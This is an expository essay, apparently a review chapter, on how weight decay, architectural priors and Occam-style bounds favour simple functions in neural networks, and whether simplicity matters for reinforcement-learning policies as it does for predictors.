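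Most of the damage came from changes to the network's layout. When the search could alter only the weights, the L2 network for one kind of bracket ended 1.2% above the optimum, although its description grew to 408 bits. Gradient descent with L1 or L2 also moved away from the perfect weights on the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had already shown for one simple language that the correct network is an optimum when the objective is description length, but not with L1, L2, early stopping or dropout.

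These are tiny networks on tasks with an exact rule, where an approximation that would serve well elsewhere counts as a failure. The results are consistent with Musat's theorem, which assumes fixed precision, a well-chosen λ and very complex functions. But they show that an ordinary L2 penalty can favour a longer description over a shorter one. Engineers cannot simply penalise description length instead, because it changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow.

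### Circuits and logical formulas

Other theorems connect the weights to measures of complexity that are easier to handle than K(f). Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, uses circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function to within an error ε. A circuit needs separate gates for every step, so a short program that runs a loop a million times can require a very large circuit. Jacot argues that preferring the smallest circuit is nearly as good as preferring the shortest program, except on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length.

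Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before. The basic measure of their complexity is a sum over all the weights:

R = Σ |wᵢ| × (sensitivity of the output to wᵢ)

Rescaling does not affect R. If we multiply a weight by 10 and divide the next one by 10, the output becomes ten times less sensitive to the first weight and ten times more sensitive to the second.

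A network with a small R does not need most of its connections. We can delete weights at random, keeping the influential ones more often, and enlarge the remaining weights to compensate. By Jacot's approximate calculation, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network began with a million or a billion. The pruned network can then be converted into a circuit of similar size. The rigorous proof requires a more complicated version of R and also covers the conversion from circuits to networks.

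The two directions do not match exactly. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of a million gates, up to constant factors. R also depends on the function's smoothness as well as its circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but no network with a finite R computes it exactly. Most importantly for weight decay, R is a weighted sum of absolute values, not a sum of squares. Jacot's theorem therefore shows that some penalty on the weights would favour small circuits, but it does not show that the L2 penalty would.

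A group at Oxford obtained a more direct result for weight decay by making the network much simpler. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied networks with one hidden layer that correspond exactly to logical formulas. The inputs and the output are all 0 or 1, and each weight in the first layer is −1, 0 or 1. Every hidden unit tests for one combination of inputs, and the output is 1 if any test succeeds (or, in a negated version, if none does). The question whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, becomes

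(A and not B) or (not A and B)

This formula mentions inputs four times, and the matching network has four nonzero weights in its first layer. Each nonzero weight is 1 or −1, so its square is 1, and the smallest sum of squared first-layer weights for any function equals the length of its shortest formula.

Mingard (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, derives what weight decay does to such a network. If P₀(f) is the probability that training without decay ends at function f, and K_DNF(f) is the length of the shortest formula, then with decay

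P(f) is approximately proportional to P₀(f) × exp(−λ K_DNF(f))

The formula is approximate because it assumes that each function's smallest network dominates the larger ones that compute the same function. With λ = 0.01, a function whose formula has length 32 is multiplied by 0.73, and one of length 448 by 0.011.

Those lengths belong to two of the functions in the thesis's experiments, which trained networks with seven inputs to compute whether an odd number of the first k inputs are on (their parity). The networks were trained on between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested on the rest. Because the weights were whole numbers, training changed them at random and accepted or rejected each change based on its effect on the error and the norm. For k = 4, the run shown without decay reached 89% test accuracy, while the run with decay reached 100% and found exactly the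 shortest formula. Decay improved accuracy for every k up to 4 but not beyond, and for the parity of all seven inputs, more training data made test accuracy worse.

A short program can compute the parity of seven inputs by counting the ones, but the shortest formula of this kind for parity has length 448, the maximum for seven inputs. Weight decay pushes a network towards functions that its architecture can express with small weights, and these need not be the ones with short programs.

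### Simplicity before any regulariser

In Mingard's formula, decay modifies probabilities P₀(f) that are already far from equal, because the architecture itself makes some functions much more likely than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this effect in networks with ordinary continuous weights and no explicit regulariser. They again used functions from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. Each function is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They used a measure based on how well Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, shortens the list as a stand-in for the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

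In one experiment, researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, so it halved with each extra bit.

Mingard and colleagues varied this bias towards simple functions to test whether it explains why networks generalise. They used tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs instead of growing like ReLUs, and raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. The larger weights put the network into a chaotic regime and weakened the bias. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one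 of them at random does no better than chance on the test half.

When the target function was simple, the network with small initial weights had much lower test error than the one with large initial weights. It typically learned a function even simpler than the target, while the network with large initial weights typically learned one more complex than the target. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. No method does better than another on average over all possible targets, so a bias towards simplicity helps only because the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple.

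Mingard and colleagues estimate that the network with large initial weights still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This bias was too weak to favour simple functions overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls a little more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), then the functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A modestly weaker bias can therefore make a network arrive almost always at complex functions.

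Large initial weights might instead have harmed the networks by making gradient descent work badly. To separate the two explanations, Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from random sampling with a calculation of how well functions of each complexity can fit the data. This predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks reached, without using any information about the training process. They also found that networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs made more errors on new images when their initial weights were larger, although they could not do the full calculation for these networks.

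Large weights do not always make a function complex. In ReLU networks, the bias towards simple functions barely changed with the size of the initial weights. This is because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms by 8 multiplies its output by a power of 8, so a yes-or-no answer that depends only on the sign of the output stays the same. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that ReLU networks keep their bias towards simple functions at any depth and any size of weights, whether complexity is measured by frequency, polynomial order or compressibility. With some other units, larger weights do produce more complex functions. Networks built without common components such as residual connections can also lack the bias. Transformers with random weights, too, produce sequences of low complexity.

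*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that random weights in very wide networks are biased towards functions that give the same answer to most inputs, and that this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers.

### What an explicit regulariser adds

An explicit regulariser therefore strengthens or redirects a bias towards simplicity that most networks already have. Mingard and colleagues came close to isolating the regulariser's contribution by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit, and varying that limit. Error was lowest when the limit was just high enough to admit the target function. Raising it further hardly changed the error of the network with a strong simplicity bias but steadily increased that of the learner with no bias, so the limit helped most where the architecture did not already favour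 simple functions.

Weight decay differs from a cap, however, and in the parity experiments it did improve networks that already favoured short formulas. It was decisive when the right function was fairly probable to begin with but had many competitors with longer formulas. When the built-in bias was strongly against the right function, as with the parity of seven inputs, decay could not overcome it. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why large networks generalise at all, which they attribute largely to the built-in bias, and how to improve a network that already generalises. Weight decay is mainly relevant to the second question.

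Much of reinforcement learning does not use weight decay. A policy network trained without it usually has the same kind of architecture as a predictor, so it still begins with a similar bias towards simple functions.

None of the theorems depends on whether the function predicts or acts. In Musat's theorem, f is any computable function from strings to strings. It could map a chess position to a forecast of a master's move or to the move that the network itself will play. If the shortest programs for these two functions are equally long, their minimum norms are asymptotically the same. The minimum norm measures a policy's complexity just as it does a predictor's, but it does not indicate how much reward the policy will earn.

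## Why limited data favours simple predictors and simple policies

A function's complexity affects how far we can trust its score on a limited sample, although it does not indicate how well the function will perform.

### The Occam bound

Take a predictor that answers yes-or-no questions. Its training error is the share of the n training examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. If we choose the function before seeing the data, the examples are independent trials of it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then limits the chance that the training error is much too low:

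P(true error > training error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than 0.02 is at most about 0.0003.

But training compares many functions on the same data and keeps one that fits well. Under this inequality, up to 335 out of a million functions could, on average, have training errors that are too low by more than 0.02, and a search for the lowest training error tends to pick one of those functions.

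To cover every function at once, we can divide a total failure probability d among them. Before seeing the data, we fix a code for functions in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If K is the length of a codeword in bits, then the sum of 2^(−K) over all the codewords is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). We can therefore allow each function a failure probability of d × 2^(−K), and the chance that the guarantee fails for any function is at most d. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to d × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − d, every function satisfies

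true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)]

K can be a version of Kolmogorov complexity or the description length under any other code fixed in advance. A function with a long description gets a smaller share of d, so its margin is wider. For n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06 at K = 100 and 0.19 at K = 1,000. At K = 10,000 it is 0.59, which is useless for a yes-or-no question.

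Suppose that a 100-bit function gets 8% of the training examples wrong and a 1,000-bit function gets 1% wrong. With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees a true error of at most 14% for the simple function and 20% for the complex one. With a million examples, the guarantees are 8.6% and 2.9%. The bound therefore favours the simple function only while data are scarce.

A complex function can still do much better than its guarantee. For the dropout network, with 65 million weights and 60,000 training images, the margin would be about 19 even at one bit per weight. No error rate can exceed 1, and this network's was 0.95%. To get a useful bound for a large network, we need a description far shorter than a list of its weights.

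### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

The proof uses description length only to limit the number of candidate functions. Fewer than 2^(K+1) functions have descriptions of K bits or fewer, and any other set of that size, chosen in advance, would have an equally good guarantee. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 and called the role of simplicity "only incidental to the analysis". The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later argued that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm restricted to the most complex functions would learn just as well.

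*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* argues that a learner may be unable to start with the most complex functions, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. But there is a shortest length, so the learner can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until the candidates include the right function, without knowing anything else about it. The paper presents this as a practical reason to search simple functions first, not as evidence that they are true.

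*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) gives a stronger justification, which applies to classes of functions rather than to single functions. It measures a class by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. If a class can fit every labelling of a thousand examples, a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence that the chosen function is right.

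A central theorem of learning theory is that training errors are a dependable guide to true errors for a whole class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of the class is finite. The smaller the dimension, the fewer examples the guarantee requires. Sterkenburg calls the resulting case for simplicity a means-ends argument. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to choose a simple class, and the argument does not assume that the world is simple.

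A class of functions can have few parameters and still be complex in this sense. The functions sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can fit any labelling of suitably placed points. The simplest class can also be a poor choice. A class with one function has the best possible guarantee, but it leaves nothing to learn and its only function may be bad. We have to use prior knowledge about the problem to limit how far we simplify.

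*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2025), a sequel with the same main title, extends the argument to regularisation. The learner now arranges many classes in a sequence, rather than choosing one, and minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the function's class. One of Sterkenburg's examples has 100 nested classes with dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best function is in class 25, the margin is a little over half that of a learner that treats all the functions alike. If the best function appears only in class 100, the margin is about 2% wider than that learner's. Preferring simplicity can therefore narrow the margin a lot, and at worst widens it slightly.

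The penalty also helps the engineer notice a badly chosen sequence. If the learner selects a function from a late class, or one with high training error from an early class, the sequence probably did not suit the problem and the engineer should try another.

Critics object that the choice of code or sequence is itself prior knowledge. The derivation of the Occam bound requires a code that does not depend on the data, but before seeing any data we could design one that gives some wildly oscillating polynomial a one-bit description. The bound would still hold, with a narrow margin for that polynomial, though the polynomial would almost certainly fit the data badly. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos bases the objection on the fact that no preference among functions works best for every possible target. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for background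 facts about the subject.

Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are relative to the chosen sequence, but argues that regularising is a good strategy even for someone unsure that the sequence is right. This argument supports fixing some order of preference in advance, but does not show which order is best. It therefore supports weight decay only to the extent that functions with small weights suit the tasks people set. Sterkenburg does not claim that the argument covers early stopping or dropout.

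### From errors to returns

None of this mathematics requires a prediction. Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so we can replace the error of a predictor with the return of a policy. If returns always lie between 0 and 1 and we describe policies in a code fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − d every policy satisfies

true return ≥ average return over n episodes − √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)]

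If returns range from 0 to 100 instead, the margin is 100 times as large.

Policies are harder to score than predictors. A labelled photograph can test every image classifier, but the record of a chess game shows only what happened after the moves that one policy chose, so it cannot be used to score a policy that would have opened differently. Kearns, Mansour and Ng note in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that the obvious solution is to play separate episodes with every policy. The number of episodes then grows in proportion to the number of policies. When all candidates share the same examples, as predictors do, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

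One remedy uses a simulator that can try every action in a situation. It simulates each action once from the starting point, then once from each resulting situation, and so on, building a tree. Every policy follows some path through this tree, so the same tree can be used to score all of them. But with two actions and 20 steps, a single tree has over a million end points.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) instead reuses the simulator's random numbers. For backgammon, this would mean writing out 1,000 long lists of dice rolls and making every policy play one game with each list. A policy's result on a given list never changes, and the lists are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each policy. The scores of different policies are correlated because they share the dice. This does not affect the Occam bound, because the chance that at least one policy's guarantee fails is at most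 the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are correlated.

Ng and Jordan used the method to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal one kilometre away. The policy had 30 adjustable weights, and they scored it using only 30 fixed sets of random numbers. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 new rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, whereas others' earlier policies typically took about 7 km.

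They also constructed a case in which very simple policies overfit. Every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true return of 0. But there are infinitely many actions, and for each one the simulator uses a different rule to turn the random number into a reward. For any finite set of random numbers we fix, some action's rule gives a reward of 1 on all of them, so the policy "always take that action" gets a perfect score on that set.

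Most of these policies take many bits to describe, even though they all ignore the situation. Each policy has to specify its action, and with infinitely many actions, most names are long. The Occam bound counts the bits in the name as part of K. The more random numbers we fix, the longer the name of an action that succeeds on all of them usually is, so the margin stays wide enough to cover the false score.

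### Picking the luckiest policy

The margin protects against an error that arises even when an agent works in exactly the environment where it trained. Suppose we have 1,000 policies, each with a true return of 0.5, and score each on 25 episodes that end in a win (1) or a loss (0). The standard deviation of a score is 0.1, so most scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the scores are independent, the best of the 1,000 policies will on average score about 0.81, but its expected score on new episodes is still 0.5.

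If we add a better policy, with a true return of 0.6, it has only a 3% chance of winning 20 or more of its 25 episodes, while the luckiest of the others will usually win 20 or 21. Choosing the highest score will therefore nearly always give us a policy with a true return of 0.5.

We can reduce the error by considering fewer policies or by playing more episodes. With ten policies instead of 1,000, the best score would average about 0.65. With 2,500 episodes per policy instead of 25, the best of the 1,000 would score about 0.53, and the better policy would stand out. Testing policies on the same episodes often helps too, because policies that behave alike then get similar scores, which leaves fewer separate chances for a high score by luck.

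A preference for short descriptions has the same effect as considering fewer policies. We choose a complicated policy over a simple one only if its score is higher by some margin. This is an Occam's razor for policies, but it depends on having few episodes. As the number of episodes n grows, the margin shrinks towards zero for every policy of fixed complexity, and eventually we choose the policy with the highest true return, however long its description is.

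### Planning with a wrong model

An agent with a learned model of its environment can search for the policy with the highest return according to the model. Because the search selects policies for high predicted returns, it favours those whose returns the model overestimates, even if the model's errors are small on average. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting.

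A robot might cross a narrow ledge twice without falling, even though it falls one time in five on average. A model based on those two crossings puts the risk at zero. According to the model, a plan that crosses the ledge ten times is certain to succeed, but its real chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Such errors can accumulate more in plans with more steps.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with a poor model can get more reward by planning fewer steps ahead. The paper distinguishes the discount rate that defines the agent's real task from the lower one it plans with. A discount rate γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means about ten steps and 0.99 about a hundred.

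Jiang and colleagues proved that a shorter horizon (a smaller γ) leaves fewer policies to choose from. They fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of rules for how actions lead to new situations. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, and there is just one such policy (unless two actions tie). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set, because a policy that is best under a short horizon is also best under a longer one in a slowed-down version of the same environment, where each action sometimes leaves the agent where it is. With ten situations and two actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1.

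Their bound on the return lost through planning has two parts. If γ* is the task's discount rate, γ the lower planning rate, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2 / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/d) / (2n)]

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, N the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. The first part is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ*. The second part comes from errors in the model and grows with γ. This second part closely resembles the margin in the Occam bound, with ln N in place of K ln 2.

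To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The agents built their models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. The task's discount rate was 0.99, but the discount rate that gave the best real results when used for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. In a related experiment, a longer horizon always improved the return predicted from the model, while the real return first rose and then fell. Similarly, when a predictor overfits, its training error keeps falling while its test error first falls and then rises.

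The bound correctly predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. When Arumugam and colleagues evaluated it for the same kind of environment, considering only the immediate reward was best according to the bound until the agent had tried each action about 50,000 times in every situation. In practice, an intermediate horizon was best after a few dozen short runs.

A planner can overfit even with a perfect simulator if the agent can run the simulator only a limited number of times. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, an algorithm that plans by sampling possible futures, on the RockSample task. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures per decision, an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

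An engineer can use held-out data to choose the horizon, as with early stopping. Jiang and colleagues built one model from two thirds of the recorded transitions, planned with it at several discount rates, and scored the resulting policies in a second model built from the remaining third. They repeated this for each third and chose the rate with the highest average score. The method did nearly as well as the best fixed rate at every amount of data, although a model built from a small validation set can give a biased score.

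Other work adapts the horizon to the circumstances. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each situation and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports that a short horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't fully observe its situation.

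### Restricting the policy itself

A short horizon restricts policies indirectly, and the remaining policies may not be simple in other respects. For example, "take the action with the highest immediate reward" can be a complicated function if the rewards follow a complicated pattern. It has a short description only if the rewards are treated as already known.

Lowering the discount rate also regularises the critic, which learns from the error R + γ v(s′) − v(s). If γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9 and v(s′) is 10, this error falls by 0.9, which pushes the estimate v(s) down. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several learning rules, a lower discount rate is equivalent to an extra penalty term in the loss. A lower rate may therefore improve results by improving the critic, so the improvement alone does not show that the policy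 needed to be simpler.

Arumugam and colleagues tried two restrictions on the policy. In the first, the agent planned on the assumption that it would sometimes act at random, with probability ε. This made plans that need a precise sequence of actions less attractive, such as those that exploit a small error in the model. In random environments like those of Jiang and colleagues, intermediate values of ε gave the best real results, and the best value fell as the amount of data grew. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that ε may work much like a short horizon, because random actions make the distant future less predictable and reduce its influence on the plan.

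The more direct test varied the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent fires thrusters to land a simulated spacecraft. Arumugam and colleagues recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps and trained a neural network on them to predict what each action would do. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning inside this learned model, using networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units, and averaged the results of 40 runs. Reward in the model kept rising with network size, but performance in Lunar Lander itself declined beyond about 250 units.

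They also proved a general inequality that explains the pattern. Suppose that we choose the policy in a restricted class that does best in the model. Compared with the best policy of any kind, the most it can lose in the real environment is

(loss from restricting the class) + 2 × (largest gap between model return and real return in the class)

Enlarging the class can only reduce the first term and increase the second. Suppose the best policy in a class has a real return of 0.7, the best possible return is 0.8, and the model's error is at most 0.05 for every policy in the class. The loss is then at most 0.2. A larger class might contain the policy that earns 0.8, but if the model's error reaches 0.3 for some policies in that class, the bound on the loss rises to 0.6.

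Of these experiments, the Lunar Lander one comes closest to testing Occam's razor for policies, but it covers only one task. It also measures complexity by the number of hidden units, although a network with 2,000 units can still learn a simple policy. It doesn't test whether weight decay on a large policy network would help as much as using a smaller one.

### What changes when a policy collects its own data

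In all these examples, the agent optimised against a fixed set of episodes, random numbers or recorded experience. In on-policy training, the current policy keeps producing new episodes, which can correct a lucky estimate. If the policy that won 20 of its 25 episodes plays 100 more, it will win about 50 of them, and its average will fall from 0.80 to about 0.56. Noise still affects every policy gradient step, but it differs from batch to batch, so the policy cannot keep exploiting the chance results of one batch. Endless new examples would protect a predictor in the same way, but a policy gets them by acting, provided that episodes are easy to generate.

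New data correct underestimates less reliably than overestimates. Suppose one action is known to win half the time, and another wins 60% of the time but has been tried only five times. There is about a 9% chance that the second action has won at most once. A policy that always takes the action with the better record will then never try the second action again, so no new data will correct the underestimate. A predictor trained on a fixed record does not have this problem, because its errors do not affect the data it learns from.

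The guarantees for predictors also assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and a policy breaks this assumption by influencing its own data. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that earlier policies rarely reached, and its model or critic may be inaccurate there. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, whom Sterkenburg cites, objected that learning theory justifies Occam's razor only for passive prediction, because actions can alter the distribution from which the data came. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the theory's scope. The bound for policies partly avoids the problem by scoring whole episodes, so that the situations a policy creates count towards its return. But the bound requires either a simulator or new episodes for every policy.

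In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn from a fixed record of what other policies did. If the record lacks the situations that a new policy would reach, the agent cannot correct an optimistic estimate before the policy is used. According to *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best discount factor for planning is lower when the record is small or covers those situations poorly. The paper also shows that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model.

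## Whether simplicity matters in choosing actions as it does in forming beliefs

With enough episodes, the Occam bound no longer gives a reason to prefer simple policies. There is also a strong argument that simplicity should not matter to an agent with unlimited computing power that can calculate the exact expected return of every policy, given its beliefs about the environment.

### Probability is limited and utility is not

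The probabilities of rival hypotheses must sum to 1. If a detective raises the probability that the butler is guilty from 0.2 to 0.6, the total for the other suspects must fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A similar limit applies to codes. By Kraft's inequality, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 leave no room for a fourth, because ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. We can add a hypothesis to this code only by making another codeword longer. An efficient code therefore uses its shortest codewords for the most probable hypotheses, with about −log₂ p bits for a hypothesis of probability p.

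Because the probabilities of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, anyone who considers infinitely many of them must accept a mild form of Occam's razor. At most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more, so beyond some length of description every hypothesis must fall below 1%. The same holds for any other threshold. This razor is mild because someone can still give most of the probability to a single hypothesis of a thousand bits. The reference article *Occam's Razor* derives the principle from the related rule that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. Adding a detail to a story therefore can't make it more likely to be true.

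The expected utilities of the available actions need not add up to a fixed total. Suppose a commuter values three routes to work at 5, 4 and 3, and then learns that the third has a new bus lane. Its value may rise to 8 without lowering the others. Adding a detail to a plan can also improve it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, getting wet lowers utility by 10 and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 2. Never carrying one then lowers utility by 3 a day on average, and always carrying one lowers it by 2. Carrying it only when a reliable forecast predicts rain adds a condition but reduces the average loss to 0.6.

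Finally, the return depends only on what the policy does. One thermostat might follow the rule "heat below 19 degrees", while another looks up each temperature in a 400-row table. If both switch the heating on and off at the same temperatures, they keep the house equally warm, so the ideal agent is indifferent between them.

The comparison with a lookup table is weaker than it seems, because it also applies to predictors. A predictor written out as a table makes the same forecasts as the formula that generated it, and K(f) is the same for both versions. In forming beliefs, we use Occam's razor to choose between functions that agree on the data so far but disagree elsewhere. An agent likewise chooses between policies that behave differently, and the argument about utility does apply to that choice. If a simple policy has an expected return of 0.70 and a complicated one 0.72, the agent should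 take the complicated one. Its beliefs already include whatever preference for simple models is justified, and a further penalty on the policy would lower its expected return by 0.02 for no benefit.

### Simple models have simple best policies

An agent that prefers simple models may end up with a simple policy without trying to. Let M be a model of the environment, including its rewards, and let π be the best policy according to that model. Then

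K(π) ≤ K(M) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on M. To prove this, we write a program for π in two parts. One part is the shortest description of M. The other is a planner that tries every course of action in M, picks the best and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The same planner works for every model, so its length is constant. If the model takes 500 bits and the planner 2,000, the policy has a description of at most about 2,500 bits, even if a table of its actions would fill a library.

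The inequality could matter in posterior sampling, a reinforcement learning method. The agent draws one model at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that model for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. If its beliefs favour simple models, it will tend to draw simple ones, and the inequality then guarantees that their best policies are simple too.

An engineer can also use the inequality to decide how far to restrict a search safely. If the true model takes at most 500 bits, the best policy is among those of at most 2,500 bits, so the search can ignore all longer policies without loss. By the Occam bound, about 87,000 episodes per policy are then enough to give 95% confidence that none of the estimated returns of these policies is too high by more than 0.1.

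But the inequality holds in only one direction, because a complex environment can have a simple best policy. Suppose a machine pays out whenever the player presses the left button, while its screen shows a feature film. A full model of what the player sees has to include the film, which may take billions of bits, but the best policy is just "press left". A preference for simple policies would therefore favour the right action, even though a preference for simple models would count against this environment.

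An agent with many different goals has less scope for such shortcuts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, an algorithm can extract an approximate model of the environment from its policy. The model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. Since the extraction algorithm has a fixed length, the policy cannot be much simpler than the model extracted from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve randomness or that the agent observes only in part. For a general agent, then, a preference for simple policies comes close to a preference for simple models, but the theorem does not apply to the player at the machine, who has only one goal.

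Either way, the justification for simplicity comes from beliefs. A posterior sampling agent never penalises a policy for being complicated. If the evidence points to a complicated model whose best policy is also complicated, the agent follows that policy.

### Short to describe, slow to run

The inequality leaves out computing time, as chess shows. A program that encodes the rules and searches every line of play to the end might take 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits, so perfect play has a short description. But a typical position allows about 35 moves, so ten moves by each side produce about 8 × 10³⁰ lines of play. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 240 trillion years to look that far ahead, and many games last much longer.

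A network that chooses its move in a single pass cannot carry out this search, because it performs the same fixed number of steps in every position. Its weights must already contain whatever the search would find. Nobody knows how large a network would have to be to play perfectly this way. Regularities in chess might keep it small, but without them it would have to store results for an enormous number of positions, making it far larger than the short program that plays perfectly by searching.

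This affects what weight decay could achieve. Musat's theorem about small weights covers only looped transformers, which could in principle run the search. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot run it, and an L2 penalty on such a network might rule out perfect play even though K(π) is small. Chess is also the kind of task that Jacot excludes from the argument for small circuits.

If computing time is scarce, the agent has a reason to prefer policies that need little of it. This differs from preferring short descriptions, and the two preferences conflict in chess, where the short program is far too slow to use but the huge network would answer after a fixed number of steps.

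We can avoid the difficulty by replacing the perfect planner with a practical one, such as a program that looks six moves ahead and counts the pieces. If h is this planner, the resulting policy can be described in at most about K(M) + K(h) bits. This policy is short and usable, but it is no longer the best one. The inequality therefore does not guarantee that a simple, fast policy will also play well.

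### Rules, policies and values

Computer scientists have proved similar gaps between an environment's rules and the functions an agent needs to act well in it. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes an environment that we can picture as a row of n lamps. Each action flips two lamps, and the agent earns a reward whenever all the lamps are off. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute these rules with a fixed number of layers and a modest number of gates.

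The value function is harder to compute than a good policy. Flipping two lamps never changes whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if the number is even at the start. A critic therefore has to compute parity to predict whether a situation has any value. Parity is the function that took the longest possible formula in Mingard's experiments, and with a fixed number of layers, the number of gates it needs grows exponentially with n. A good policy is still easy to state: turn off any two lit lamps, and when all are off, choose the same lamp twice so that nothing changes. The actor can follow this rule without computing whether the reward is reachable.

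For several simulated robots, Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to approximate the rules of movement, the rewards and the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected return from each possible action. The errors were consistently highest for the Q-function.

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) consider the theoretical gap in this earlier work too small to matter much for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions. They construct environments with larger gaps. In one, the agent sees a logical formula with n variables and must first decide whether to give up for a reward of 0.5. If it continues, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and receives 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise.

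The rules of this environment are again simple, but to choose the right first action, the agent has to know whether any assignment makes the formula true. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method for solving it would also solve a vast range of other problems quickly, and most theorists believe none exists. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments to try. Feng and Zhong show that, under standard conjectures, no network with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only polynomially with n can represent the best policy or its value function. As in chess, though, a short program can solve the problem by trying every assignment.

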